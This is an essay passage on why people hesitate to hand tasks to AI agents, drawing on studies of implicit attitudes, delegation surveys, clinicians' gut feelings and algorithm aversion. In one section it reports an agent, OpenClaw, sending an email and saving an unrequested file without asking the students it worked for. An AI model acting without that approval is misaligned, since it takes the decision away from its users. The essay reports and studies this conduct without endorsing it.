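The scores do contain some signal, however. People who worked in AI had less negative automatic attitudes than others and stated more positive opinions, though occupation explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in scores. Women had slightly more negative attitudes than men on both measures.

Smaller studies of robots have found similar results. Koch (2017), in *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction*, found a weak negative relationship between the automatic and stated attitudes of 53 participants. In a sample of that size, a correlation between about −0.27 and 0.27 could easily be due to chance. So the result gives little reason to think that people who speak well of robots have more negative automatic responses to them than others do.

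In *Do You Know if You Trust a Robot?*, Volante, Sanders and colleagues (2016) gave participants a timed Implicit Association Test and then had them work with robots that behaved either reliably or unreliably. The test showed reservations about trusting a robot over a human. The trust participants later reported depended on how reliable the robot had been, and Volante and colleagues concluded that reliability remained a dominant influence. Because participants took the test before they met the robots, the experiment can't show whether a good record also changes the automatic response. Repeating the test as the record grew would help decide between the accounts of the manager's hesitation.

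In *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013) studied how automatic attitudes to automation affect trust in a particular automated system. They concluded that users may be unable to say accurately why they trust a system as much as they do, and that researchers may need to measure both automatic and self-reported attitudes to understand that trust. This is a weaker claim than saying that people's automatic responses contradict their beliefs. For example, the manager could be wrong about why she trusts the agent with routine changes even if her belief and her automatic response both favour letting it make them.

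### What a test score can support

In the study by Fietta and colleagues, a score above 0.2 means that a person was slower to pair AI with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones when the other category was people. Someone who likes AI but likes people more could get such a score without any conflict between belief and automatic response. The questionnaire asked for an opinion of AI with no comparison, and Fietta and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures should have matched more closely. They also note that all their pictures showed AI replacing people, for instance a delivery drone and a delivery boy, or a war drone and a soldier. A person can dislike war drones and still be comfortable with a coding agent. The words, such as "lovely" and "nasty", have more to do with liking than with trust.

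Critics of the Implicit Association Test also object that the same person's score can change a good deal from one sitting to the next. If the correlation between two sittings were 0.5, a manager who scored one standard deviation above average on Monday would be expected to score only half a standard deviation above it on Friday. Researchers can still use such a test to compare the averages of large groups, but a company shouldn't use one result to decide which managers secretly distrust AI.

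Scores also predict behaviour only weakly. In the spider study that Nagel describes, this test was among those that failed to distinguish people with the phobia from people without it, although the two groups behave very differently around spiders. She also cites a large review which found that automatic measures predict behaviour mainly when people have little opportunity or motivation to control it. The manager has all evening to think about the migration and good reason to be careful, so a score should predict her decision less well than that of an operator who has two seconds to accept or reject an alarm.

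In these studies, response times vary in ways that people's stated opinions of AI don't predict. This supports the view that those opinions leave something out, but it doesn't show that the missing part is distrust or that it stops anyone from handing over a task.

Merritt and her colleagues suggest that people's automatic attitudes might be used to calibrate trust, or bring it into line with what a system can do. Olson and Fazio's results make this sound feasible. But repeatedly pairing an agent's name with pleasant words would presumably work as well for a bad agent as for a good one. Fietta and colleagues mention that a negative automatic attitude to AI may protect people. If the manager wants to lose her hesitation, she would do better to start migrations on test copies and watch them finish, because she will see the agent fail if it isn't up to the job.

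## Why people keep tasks that they expect an AI to do well

Suppose the manager expects the agent to do the migration well and wouldn't hesitate to let it start. She may still give the work to a junior engineer who needs the practice. More test runs won't change her mind, because she already has no doubts about the agent. On this view, many refusals to delegate happen for similar reasons. For example, people keep a task because they value doing it or want the result to be their own, and an AI system's reliability has no bearing on either reason.

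One way to tell whether the manager is keeping the migration only because she worries about failure is to imagine that the agent is certain to succeed. If she would still keep it, she has another reason.

The threshold rule can account for these reasons, because the threshold rises with the value of the alternative. Suppose that having the junior engineer make a routine change is worth $1,200 to the company, including the value of what she learns. With the earlier figures of $1,000 gained if the agent succeeds and $4,000 lost if it fails, the agent's threshold is (1,200 + 4,000)/(1,000 + 4,000), or 104 per cent. No agent can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time, so the manager could believe that the agent never fails and still be right not to give it the task.

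### Four factors in delegation

Later research on what people want to hand over to AI often builds on the four-factor framework in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019). Motivation covers whether a person enjoys the task, wants to master it or thinks it valuable. Difficulty covers the effort and skills the task takes. Risk covers how likely a failure is, how much harm it would do and whether someone must answer for it. Trust covers whether the AI can do the task, whether it would protect the user's interests, and how much the user needs it to explain its actions.

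Lubars and Tan tried the framework on 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to cleaning the house. They paid about 1,000 online workers in the United States to rate one task each and to choose who should do it, on a scale from 1 (a person alone) to 4 (the AI alone). Half the workers imagined doing the task themselves, and the other half imagined asking someone else to do it. Only the first half answered questions about motivation. No task averaged 3.5 or more, the level Lubars and Tan set for a preference for full automation.

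Among people who imagined doing the task themselves, willingness to delegate had a correlation of 0.52 with belief in the AI's ability, −0.10 with enjoyment of the task, and −0.13 with the task's perceived value. Lubars and Tan corrected for running 25 such tests, so a correlation needed a size of roughly 0.14 to be statistically significant, and the correlations for enjoyment and value fell short of that.

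These results suggest that doubts about ability matter far more than enjoyment of the task. But an average over 100 tasks can hide a reason that matters for only a few of them. For example, enjoyment may affect whether people let an AI read to their child at night but not whether they let it sort their receipts. People also disagreed about the same task almost as much as if they had answered at random, and they disagreed most about cleaning one's house and breaking up with a partner. Reasons that vary this much from person to person are hard to detect with five raters per task.

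### Tasks worth doing for their own sake

Two of the tasks allow a nearly fair comparison. Five people rated reading bedtime stories to their child, and five others rated scheduling an important business meeting. The two groups had similar trust in the AI's ability (3.2 out of 5 for the stories, 3.6 for the meeting) and thought the tasks needed little expertise. They expected a failure to do less harm with the stories. Yet the stories scored 1.8 on the four-point delegation scale and the meeting 3.0, though we would expect similar scores based on the likelihood and harm of failure alone. The largest difference was in motivation, which was 4.8 for the stories and 2.6 for the meeting. With five people per task, this is only an illustration, but fear that the AI would read badly doesn't easily explain the gap.

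Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked about this more directly in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a larger survey of 289 adults in the United States who had already used AI. The survey had 45 scenarios across nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health, and each person judged one randomly chosen scenario from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do, supposing it could do all of it. People wanted the AI to do everything in 15 per cent of the 2,601 answers and nothing in 16 per cent.

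Wheeler and colleagues also asked how much people worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could do the task. People who worried more wanted to hand over less, even after the researchers adjusted for trust in the AI to complete the task. The difference was modest. On a five-point scale of how much to hand over, going from no worry to extreme worry lowered the answer by about 0.3 points, whereas going from no trust to complete trust raised it by about 1.9.

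This is some of the best evidence for the view, though it doesn't fully control for how well people expected the AI to do. An AI that can do a whole task may still do it badly, and a single rating out of five measures expectations only roughly. If two people both answered "a moderate amount" when asked about trust, the one who worried more about fulfilment may also have doubted the AI slightly more.

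Interviews show the reason more clearly, though not how common it is. Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI system Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. One said that the more excited they were about a task, the less likely they were to give it to Claude. But most of the staff must use Claude for some tasks they would enjoy, because on average they said they would not have enjoyed 44 per cent of the work they did with Claude, and presumably they would have enjoyed the rest.

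### Authorship

A parent who reads a story aloud wants to do the reading but doesn't need to have written the story, whereas an author wants the story to be her own. Lubars and Tan mention an aspiring writer who would not get the same satisfaction from a machine's text, however good it was. Wheeler and colleagues cite a study by Fiona Draxler and others in which people who published text written by an AI felt less ownership of it. They also cite a study in which young professionals said ChatGPT undermined their sense of accomplishment when it removed the challenge.

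Authorship can matter to the recipient too. The supervisor may think the technician would explain the late delivery better than he could. But if the customer wants an apology from the person in charge, a better one from the technician won't satisfy that, and neither will one that an AI agent wrote and sent.

None of these studies measures how often authorship stops people from delegating. Wheeler and colleagues asked how much the results of a task affected a person's well-being or identity, and the answers did not predict how much people would delegate. But that question was about the results, and someone who cares about authorship cares who produced them. People who wanted the AI to do little or nothing could also tick "This task feels too personal to automate" or "I enjoy doing this task myself" as reasons. Wheeler and colleagues do not report what share ticked each one, which would be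 useful evidence here.

### Keeping a skill

Some of the staff Anthropic interviewed were afraid of losing skills. One said that when output comes so easily, it "gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". Others feared becoming worse at supervising Claude.

People may keep some work for practice because they want to remain good at programming or because they want to be able to catch the agent's mistakes. The first reason would apply even if the agent never failed. An engineer with the second reason expects the agent to make some mistakes, if not on this task then on later ones. She could be sure that the agent would handle tonight's migration well and still do it by hand, so that she can catch mistakes the agent might make in a migration next year.

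The surveys offer little support for either reason. In Lubars and Tan's data, people who wanted to master a task were no less willing to delegate it. Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted the AI to do nothing in only 10 per cent of answers about learning and skill development, the lowest share of any category. But several of those scenarios, such as making flashcards or finding instructions for a hobby project, involved preparing to learn, so people could leave them to an AI and still do the learning themselves.

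### Answering for the result

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that a worker may believe an agent is highly accurate and still not want to delegate a task that is high-stakes or personally meaningful. The researchers watched 20 professionals at a large technology company (five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering) work with a coding agent. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave their jobs, and they thought aloud as they worked.

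Several people wanted to understand the result because they would have to answer for it. One designer said he would not leave a vague task entirely to an AI if he had to "present the result to leadership and be responsible for it". A product manager said she researched what she didn't know so she could "own" her output.

The manager might worry about being blamed for the migration or about having to explain it. Nobody would blame her for a migration that went well, so the first worry is about failure. But even after a perfect migration, a customer might ask why the company had merged two of his addresses, and she would have to explain it. She couldn't do that if she had handed every decision to the agent and never read the log. She could solve this by asking the agent for a record of its decisions and reading it, so the need to explain the work is a better reason to study it than to do it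 herself.

The experiment shows that understanding the work can mean completing less of it. Ma and colleagues graded how complete each person's work was and asked questions to see how well the person understood it. The seven who understood their work best completed an average of 30 per cent of what the task required, compared with 76 per cent for the eleven who understood less. Two designers handed in everything the task required but could not explain how their models worked.

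The study can't show that people stayed involved for reasons other than doubt, because the agent was likely to fail. The data did not record who had left the company, so a model needed a stand-in for this. Left alone, the agent tended to build the stand-in from the same measurements it then used for prediction, which made its near-perfect reported accuracy meaningless. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 submitted one with this fault without noticing. Anyone who suspected such a mistake had good reason to stay involved. The participant who reported the most trust in AI beforehand still examined the data and chose the method himself. He said he wanted to validate what the agent was telling him, so he is not a clear case of someone keeping a task despite high trust.

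Their explanations also warrant some caution, because seven of the 12 participants with less expertise were less involved in the work than they had said they usually would be.

### Privacy

Wheeler and colleagues imagine a woman called Maya, who happily lets an agent rebook a flight but hesitates when it offers to turn the notes in her therapy journal into a full entry. The agent might write the entry beautifully, but it would have to read her notes first, and if she minds that, good writing won't make her mind it less.

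People in the survey worried about privacy most in mental health and personal finance, and equally in both. Yet they wanted the AI to do nothing in 32 per cent of the mental health answers and only 19 per cent of the finance answers. They wanted it to do everything in 17 per cent of the finance answers. Something other than privacy must account for much of this difference, and mental health was also the area where people trusted the AI least. Once Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for trust and the other factors, privacy concern did not predict how much people would delegate.

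Privacy may still matter. If Maya worries about her notes, she may also say that she doesn't trust the agent to write the entry. Adjusting for trust then removes the part of her reluctance that came from privacy. The survey also included only people who had used AI before, so it probably missed some of those who object most strongly to sharing their data.

### Good work that nobody approved

An agent may do something well that it should not have done at all. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, use "delegation regret" to describe the reaction of a user who accepts that the work is competent but wishes the agent had asked first. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. The tasks differed in how private the information was, how much a mistake would matter, and whether anyone could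 undo the result. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

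All 20 students objected to the agent sending the email without showing it to anyone. They were much less bothered by the submission check, where a mistake could have worse consequences, because the agent only identified a file and left the student to submit it. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the students minded the lack of authorization, not the quality of the email.

The ratings don't fully support that conclusion. Students also thought the email was the agent's least successful piece of work, so they may have wanted to see it before it went out because they found it mediocre. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but objected that "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context", which is a worry about whether the email was right. All the students also did the tasks in the same order, so none of them had seen the agent send anything before the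 email. A better test would show everyone the same excellent email, half of them before it was sent and half afterwards.

In a smaller but more convincing incident, the agent was planning the schedule when it saved an extra file that nobody had asked for. This surprised eight students, although the schedule was useful and the file did no harm. One complained that the agent hadn't mentioned the file. Few students wanted to approve the scheduling task in advance, so they may have wanted to be told about the file more than to be asked first.

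The manager could likewise object to an agent that merged duplicate customer records without being asked, even if she were sure it would merge them correctly. Telling the agent to leave duplicates alone might resolve her objection, provided it complied, but making it better at merging wouldn't.

### How much people hand over

What people do with an agent may differ from what they say they want. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 students 16 small jobs on a website, such as reading, creating, updating and deleting records. Fifty of the students could do each job by hand or ask a chat assistant to do it. The experimenters told these fifty that the assistant could do all the jobs, and told half of them to use it as much as possible.

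The students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per deletion, the same as for reading a record and slightly more than the 0.25 for updating one, and the differences were small enough to be chance. If they had been avoiding risk, they should have kept the deletions for themselves. About half the variation in use of the assistant came from differences between people, and some hardly used it even when told to rely on it.

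These students kept jobs after hearing that the assistant could do them, which seems to fit the view, but Dizon and colleagues didn't measure trust, so we don't know whether the students believed what they heard. They may instead have kept the jobs because delegating saved little time. Students told to rely on the assistant took 47 seconds per job, and students with no assistant took 48. Staff at Anthropic similarly said they kept short tasks because they could finish them in the time it would take to explain them.

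Dizon and colleagues call their result on risk inconclusive. When delegation is measured by counting messages, a student who needed three attempts to explain a deletion appears to delegate more than one who needed a single sentence. Deleting a record from a website built for an experiment also harms nobody. So the finding doesn't contradict the students who objected to an unapproved email. It suggests that some people keep tasks out of a general habit of doing things themselves, but that habit would not explain why a manager who has accepted 980 changes from an agent refuses to let it do one migration.

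The most direct figures for professional work come from Anthropic's report on how its own staff use its AI system, Claude. Staff said they used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 per cent of it. Because Anthropic sells Claude, it has an interest in showing that people rely on it heavily, so the low figure for full delegation is somewhat more credible than the 50 per cent productivity gain the same staff reported.

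The figure still doesn't measure unwillingness. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks staff what share of their work they "could" fully delegate a year later, and an engineer who could hand over a design but would rather not might answer either way. When staff explained why they delegated so little, they mostly talked about checking complex or high-stakes work, which reflects doubt that the AI would succeed. Another Anthropic survey, of about 9,700 users, has a similar limitation because users estimated what AI could do, not what they let it do. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, about half said that AI could handle at least 30 per cent of their tasks, a weaker claim than the title makes. Measuring the gap would require asking the same people, about the same tasks, what AI could do and what they would let it do.

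If people keep a task because they doubt the AI, rather than for its own sake, they should hand over more of it as the AI improves. Anthropic's staff said they generally kept design work and decisions that needed "taste", but many said that the boundary kept shifting. Over six months, design and planning grew from 1 to 10 per cent of their use of Claude's coding tool, and the number of actions the tool took before it needed a person's input rose from about 10 to about 20. This suggests that they had kept at least some design work because earlier models weren't good enough at it. It is weaker evidence that they now hand design over, because the design and planning figure also includes engineers who ask Claude to criticize plans they wrote themselves.

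## Whether reasons that cannot be stated deserve weight

An engineer who keeps a task for practice can say so, but the manager couldn't fully explain why she kept the migration. A colleague has to decide how much weight to give her reluctance. If she would have been reluctant about any large deletion, he can learn nothing from it about tonight's migration. If she has noticed something about this job that she can't put into words, he would be foolish to ignore it. He can't find out which is true by asking how strongly she feels.

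### Accessible reasons and reliable processes

Philosophers disagree about whether trust or distrust can be justified when a person can't give her reasons. Internalists say it can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hardin thinks a rational trustor must have reasons for her estimate of the other party and for any change to that estimate. His view fits common sense when a lot is at stake. If the manager turns down work that would save the company money, her employer can fairly expect a better reason than "I just don't like it".

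Externalists ask only whether the process that produced the attitude is reliable. Carolyn McLeod defends a view of this kind. A process is reliable, in the philosopher Alvin Goldman's sense, if it tends to represent the world accurately. The trustor need not know that it does. The manager's reluctance could then be justified even if she gives no argument for it, provided that the jobs she has bad feelings about tend to go wrong.

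Baier argues that our grounds for trusting are usually too many and too varied for us to survey. A person may be responding to someone's body language, or to long experience of trusting others that she could never reduce to a rule. Philip Pettit describes a ground that a trustor can hardly hold consciously. People like to keep the good opinion of someone who trusts them, so they tend to honour the trust. Anyone who deliberately relied on this would be exploiting their wish for esteem, and on many accounts would no longer be trusting them.

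But prejudice can also produce unease that a person cannot explain. Suppose the supervisor is uneasy about the technician's call because she has a foreign accent, and he has unknowingly absorbed the idea that people who speak like her are less competent. He would find this unease as hard to explain as a sound hunch, and it would feel the same. Externalists can correctly reply that his distrust is unjustified because a stereotype is not a reliable process. This doesn't help him, since he doesn't know he is applying a stereotype and externalists don't require him to look for one. Jason D'Cruz recommends "humble trust", which includes being sceptical of one's own distrust when it matches an oppressive stereotype.

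In practice, there is a middle position. A person can know that her hunches about a kind of task are usually right without knowing what sets them off, just as she can know that a smoke alarm works without knowing how it detects smoke. She can then give the reliability of her hunches as a reason. Karen Jones includes how good a trustor someone tends to be among the factors that help to justify trust. To judge how good a trustor she is, the manager needs to know how she acquired her hunches or how often they have been right.

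### What makes a hunch worth having

Some nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and identified a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A second team confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and wrote a training programme for new staff.

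In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) use the case of a nurse who recognizes that a baby is sick to explain what a good hunch is. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein had studied skilled people such as fire commanders. They agree with Herbert Simon that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back information from memory. The nurse recognizes a sick baby much as anyone recognizes that a friend looks tired.

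People can learn to recognize such things only if their environment is regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relation to what happens next. They also need enough practice, with quick and clear feedback. A building about to collapse in a fire very probably shows early signs, and a commander with years of experience has had the chance to learn them. Public information is unlikely to contain comparable signs of how a stock will do, because the price would already reflect them. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise develops only under specifiable conditions.

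Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often suspected that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. His hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

How sure a person feels about an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is correct. When people are told that Julie, who is about to graduate, could read fluently at four, and are asked to guess her average grade, most have an immediate answer. They pick a grade about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only loosely related. Kahneman and Klein say that mistaken intuitions like this one feel the same as correct ones.

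Someone who is good at one task may not be good at another, even within the same job. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. The supervisor has checked several hundred of the technician's reports and learned which were wrong, so his sense that something is off in a report deserves attention. His sense that a telephone call will go badly deserves attention only if he has also heard many such calls and learned how they ended.

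### Gut feelings about sick children

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, counted how often clinicians' hunches were right. Family doctors and community paediatricians in Flanders recorded two separate judgments at the end of each consultation, before any results from further tests. They noted whether the child seemed seriously ill, based on the history and examination, and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. Of 3,890 children, 21 later spent at least a day in hospital with a serious infection, most often pneumonia.

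| | Gut feeling, serious infection | Gut feeling, no serious infection | No gut feeling, serious infection | No gut feeling, no serious infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,890 children | 13 | 107 | 8 | 3,762 |
| The 3,369 whom doctors judged not seriously ill | 2 | 44 | 4 | 3,319 |

The doctors had the feeling about 120 children, and roughly nine in ten of these were false alarms. But 13 of the children (11 per cent) had a serious infection, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others.

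The bottom row is closer to the manager's case, because there the doctor's explicit assessment was reassuring and the only reason for concern was a feeling. Acting on every such feeling could have caught two of the six infections that the assessment missed, but it would also have meant 44 false alarms. That seems worthwhile if acting means getting a second opinion. But six cases are very few, and the data are compatible with doctors having such a feeling about anywhere from 4 per cent to all of the infections that their assessments miss.

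The doctors were far more likely to have such a feeling when a parent said the illness was unlike any the child had had before. Drowsiness, convulsions and changed breathing also contributed. The features that Van den Bruel and colleagues recorded accounted for only about a third of the variation in these feelings. More experienced doctors had them less often, perhaps because they had learned to include the same signs in their ordinary assessment. Their feelings were no more accurate than those of junior colleagues.

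A larger study in England was less encouraging. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018) analysed 8,377 children with a cough and respiratory infection. Clinicians reported a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20 per cent of them. Within 30 days, 1.8 per cent of that group went into hospital, against 0.7 per cent of the rest. But the difference almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as the child's age, wheezing, and skin drawing in around the ribs with each breath. The feeling still had a large effect on treatment. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82 per cent of the children they had a feeling about and 26 per cent of the others, and the association remained strong after adjustment.

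The clinicians in England may have used the term more loosely, since they reported the feeling over six times as often as those in Flanders. Turnbull and colleagues again found no clear link with hospital admission when they looked only at children whom the clinician had a bad feeling about but rated as mildly ill. Their estimate for this group was imprecise, though even its upper limit was far below the Belgian result. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, another study of feverish children, also found that the feeling that a child was seriously ill had limited value, especially when it came from trainees. A sense of reassurance did predict that the child had no serious bacterial infection.

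The English result suggests that a feeling can be linked to bad outcomes and still add no information beyond signs that anyone could write down. If the manager becomes uneasy whenever a job touches a lot of old files, the company could count the old files instead, and the count might do better than she does. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests and built a statistical model of how each clinician judged. The models were almost always more accurate on new patients than the clinicians they imitated, because they weighed the same cues the same way every time.

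### Stated reasons may not be the real ones

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, give grounds for doubting that a refusal with a reason must be better founded than one without. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. All four pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

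In another experiment, students memorized pairs of words and later named the first example they could think of in various categories. Those who had learned "ocean" with "moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of expected answers doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they explained their choice by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

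Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by working out what plausibly caused their behaviour, much as an onlooker would. These explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments don't measure how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life. Still, an onlooker would guess the same reason the manager gave, that a mistake would be serious. Her reluctance could have a different cause, even one as irrelevant as the order of the stockings.

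More recent work suggests that people know more about their choices than this. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways, as rental homes do. Participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers inferred the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between stated and inferred weights ranged from 0.57 to 0.86. Between a third and a half of participants correctly described their whole method of choosing, two to three times the proportion expected by chance. Participants were also more accurate than informed observers, which is hard to explain if people only guess at their own reasons as an observer would.

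These participants were reporting on attributes they knew they were comparing, which is where Nisbett and Wilson would also expect the most accurate reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking experiment, draws a related distinction between the process of deciding and the psychological causes behind it. On this view, people can introspect the process, but researchers have wrongly expected introspection to reveal the causes. The manager may know that she compared the agent with an engineer, but not why she judged the agent to be worse.

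The manager can use her unease without knowing its cause. Klein suggests a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and each person spends two minutes writing down why. Suppose she writes that the agent misread dates in the oldest records. An engineer can test that on a copy of the database. If the agent does misread them, it hardly matters whether that was what bothered her.

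### What a hunch does to the odds

Suppose the manager's hunches are of a useful kind. The agent fails at 2 per cent of its jobs, and she has a bad feeling before 60 per cent of the failures and 10 per cent of the successes. In 1,000 jobs there will be 20 failures, 12 of them after a bad feeling, and 980 successes, 98 of them after a bad feeling. Bayes' rule gives the chance of failure once she has the feeling. With F for failure, S for success and H for the hunch, it is

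P(F | H) = P(H | F)P(F) / [P(H | F)P(F) + P(H | S)P(S)]

= (0.60 × 0.02) / (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.012 / 0.110 ≈ 11%

When she has a bad feeling, the chance of failure is more than five times its usual 2 per cent, even though a colleague would be right to complain that her bad feelings are wrong eight times out of nine. When she has none, the chance falls to 8 in 890, or 0.9 per cent. These differences arise because she has a bad feeling before 60 per cent of failures but only 10 per cent of successes. If she had one before 60 per cent of successes too, it would leave the chance of failure at 2 per cent, however strong the feeling was. An alief that every deletion triggers would likewise not help predict which deletions will fail.

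Whether an 11 per cent chance of failure should change her decision depends on the chance of success the task requires. When she has a bad feeling, the agent's chance of success is about 89 per cent, which is still above the 80 per cent needed for a routine change. A migration with no backup or check needs about 99.8 per cent, and the agent falls short of that even when she feels fine. Her feeling can reverse the decision only if the task requires between roughly 89 and 99 per cent.

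The migration with an engineer's check is such a case, since its threshold was about 97.3 per cent. On the earlier figures, each migration was worth $180 on average. When the manager has a bad feeling, the expected loss is about $2,140, and when she doesn't, the expected gain is about $470. If she cancels whenever she has a bad feeling, she makes an average of $415 per planned migration, counting cancelled ones as zero. Listening to her hunches therefore more than doubles the value of using the agent, even though most of the runs she cancels would have gone well.

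She can also respond to a hunch without refusing. A $300 review of a routine change normally isn't worth its cost, but after a bad feeling it saves more than $400 on average. She should have an engineer check the change before it goes in and leave the rest of the job to the agent. Van den Bruel and colleagues similarly advise doctors to follow up a gut feeling about a child with a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague and clear instructions to the parents. They warn that sending every such child to hospital could lead to many unnecessary visits.

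The 2 per cent must be her estimate before she accounts for whatever caused the feeling. If she has already raised it because the job involves old records, and those records also make her uneasy, she will count them twice.

### Whether users of AI systems can develop good hunches

An engineer who reviews a coding agent's changes every day may well meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The agent's mistakes probably have some regular signs, such as a vague request or an unusual part of the software, and tests show within hours whether a change works. But these signs can change when the supplier replaces the model behind the agent, whereas the signs fire commanders rely on stay the same from year to year. The new version might handle old date formats perfectly and make mistakes elsewhere, while the engineer still distrusts only its work on dates.

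Mistakes that nobody sees are worse for learning, because they make a wrong judgement seem right. Suppose the engineer feels fine about a job, and the agent merges the records of two customers who share a name. Nothing seems to go wrong. A year later one of the customers complains about a missing invoice, and nobody connects it with the agent. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar problem for finance professionals and psychotherapists, who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but only late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term ones, which encourages overconfidence.

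A reliable agent also gives people little practice at recognizing failure. Only 20 of 1,000 changes were unsound, and the engineers who reviewed those 20 learned more from them than the manager did. Working with the agent for longer may not help much, since people tend to become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

Acting on a hunch can also keep the manager from learning whether it was right. If she cancels every job that worries her, she never finds out which ones would have succeeded. If she stops a migration halfway out of worry, and the interruption itself damages the records, she may conclude, much as the typhoid doctor did, that she was right to worry.

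Nobody at the company has watched this agent carry out a migration, so the manager can't have learned the signs that it is about to fail at one. But she may have seen people carry out many migrations and be able to recognize a risky one without being able to say how. Her reluctance therefore deserves more weight if she would feel it whoever did the work than if she would happily give the same migration to an engineer, since in that case her reluctance is about the agent, which she has had little chance to learn about.

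### Keeping score of hunches

The manager can find out how good her hunches are by recording them. She should write down "bad feeling" or "no bad feeling" before each job, because memory adjusts to what happens later. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people who had changed their minds after writing an essay remembered having held their new opinion a week earlier.

The Belgian study is a good model because its doctors recorded their feelings before they knew the outcome, and a panel that hadn't seen what they wrote decided which children had serious infections. The manager could likewise have an engineer who hasn't seen her notes decide which jobs failed. She should also decide in advance what counts as a bad feeling, for example one strong enough that she would pay for a review. Otherwise she may tick the box for every fifth job. If she also notes any reasons she can give,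 she can check later whether the feeling added anything to them.

The jobs must go ahead whatever she writes, so she should do this with test copies and changes that are easy to undo. Suppose ten of 500 such jobs failed, and she had a bad feeling before six of the failures and 49 of the 490 successes. These are the rates of 60 and 10 per cent used above. But with only ten failures, the true rate behind the 60 per cent could easily be anything from about 26 to 88 per cent, which would put the chance of failure after a bad feeling between 5 and 15 per cent. An engineer could produce failures faster by planting faults in some of the test runs, although these may not look like the ones the agent makes by itself. When the supplier changes the model, she should start a new tally.

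The supervisor can't measure the accuracy of a hunch about a single telephone call, but he could note how he feels before calls by everyone in his department and ask the customers afterwards how the calls went. If he is usually uneasy before calls by people with foreign accents, and their calls go as well as anyone else's, he will have found a prejudice that he couldn't have found by introspection.

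## What experiments show about stated trust and actual reliance on AI

The manager's refusal is easy to explain if she thinks the agent is less likely to succeed at migrations than at routine changes. It is harder to explain why someone would keep a task she thinks the AI would do better than she would, when she has no other objection to handing it over. To find such people, researchers have to ask participants how likely the AI is to succeed at that particular task and then observe whether they hand it over. Many experiments have asked only whether people trust the system.

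### Algorithm aversion

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even when it forecast better than a person. They called this "algorithm aversion". In 2018 the same team found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Noah Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that reluctance to use algorithms also depends on the type of task. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, notes that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, but may accept advice despite reservations about the system.

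Later reviews found no general dislike of AI. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin and colleagues, combined 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI to humans when the AI seemed more capable and the decision didn't seem to require attention to someone's individual circumstances. This preference averaged 0.27 standard deviations, which is fairly small. When either condition was missing, people preferred humans by an average of 0.50 standard deviations.

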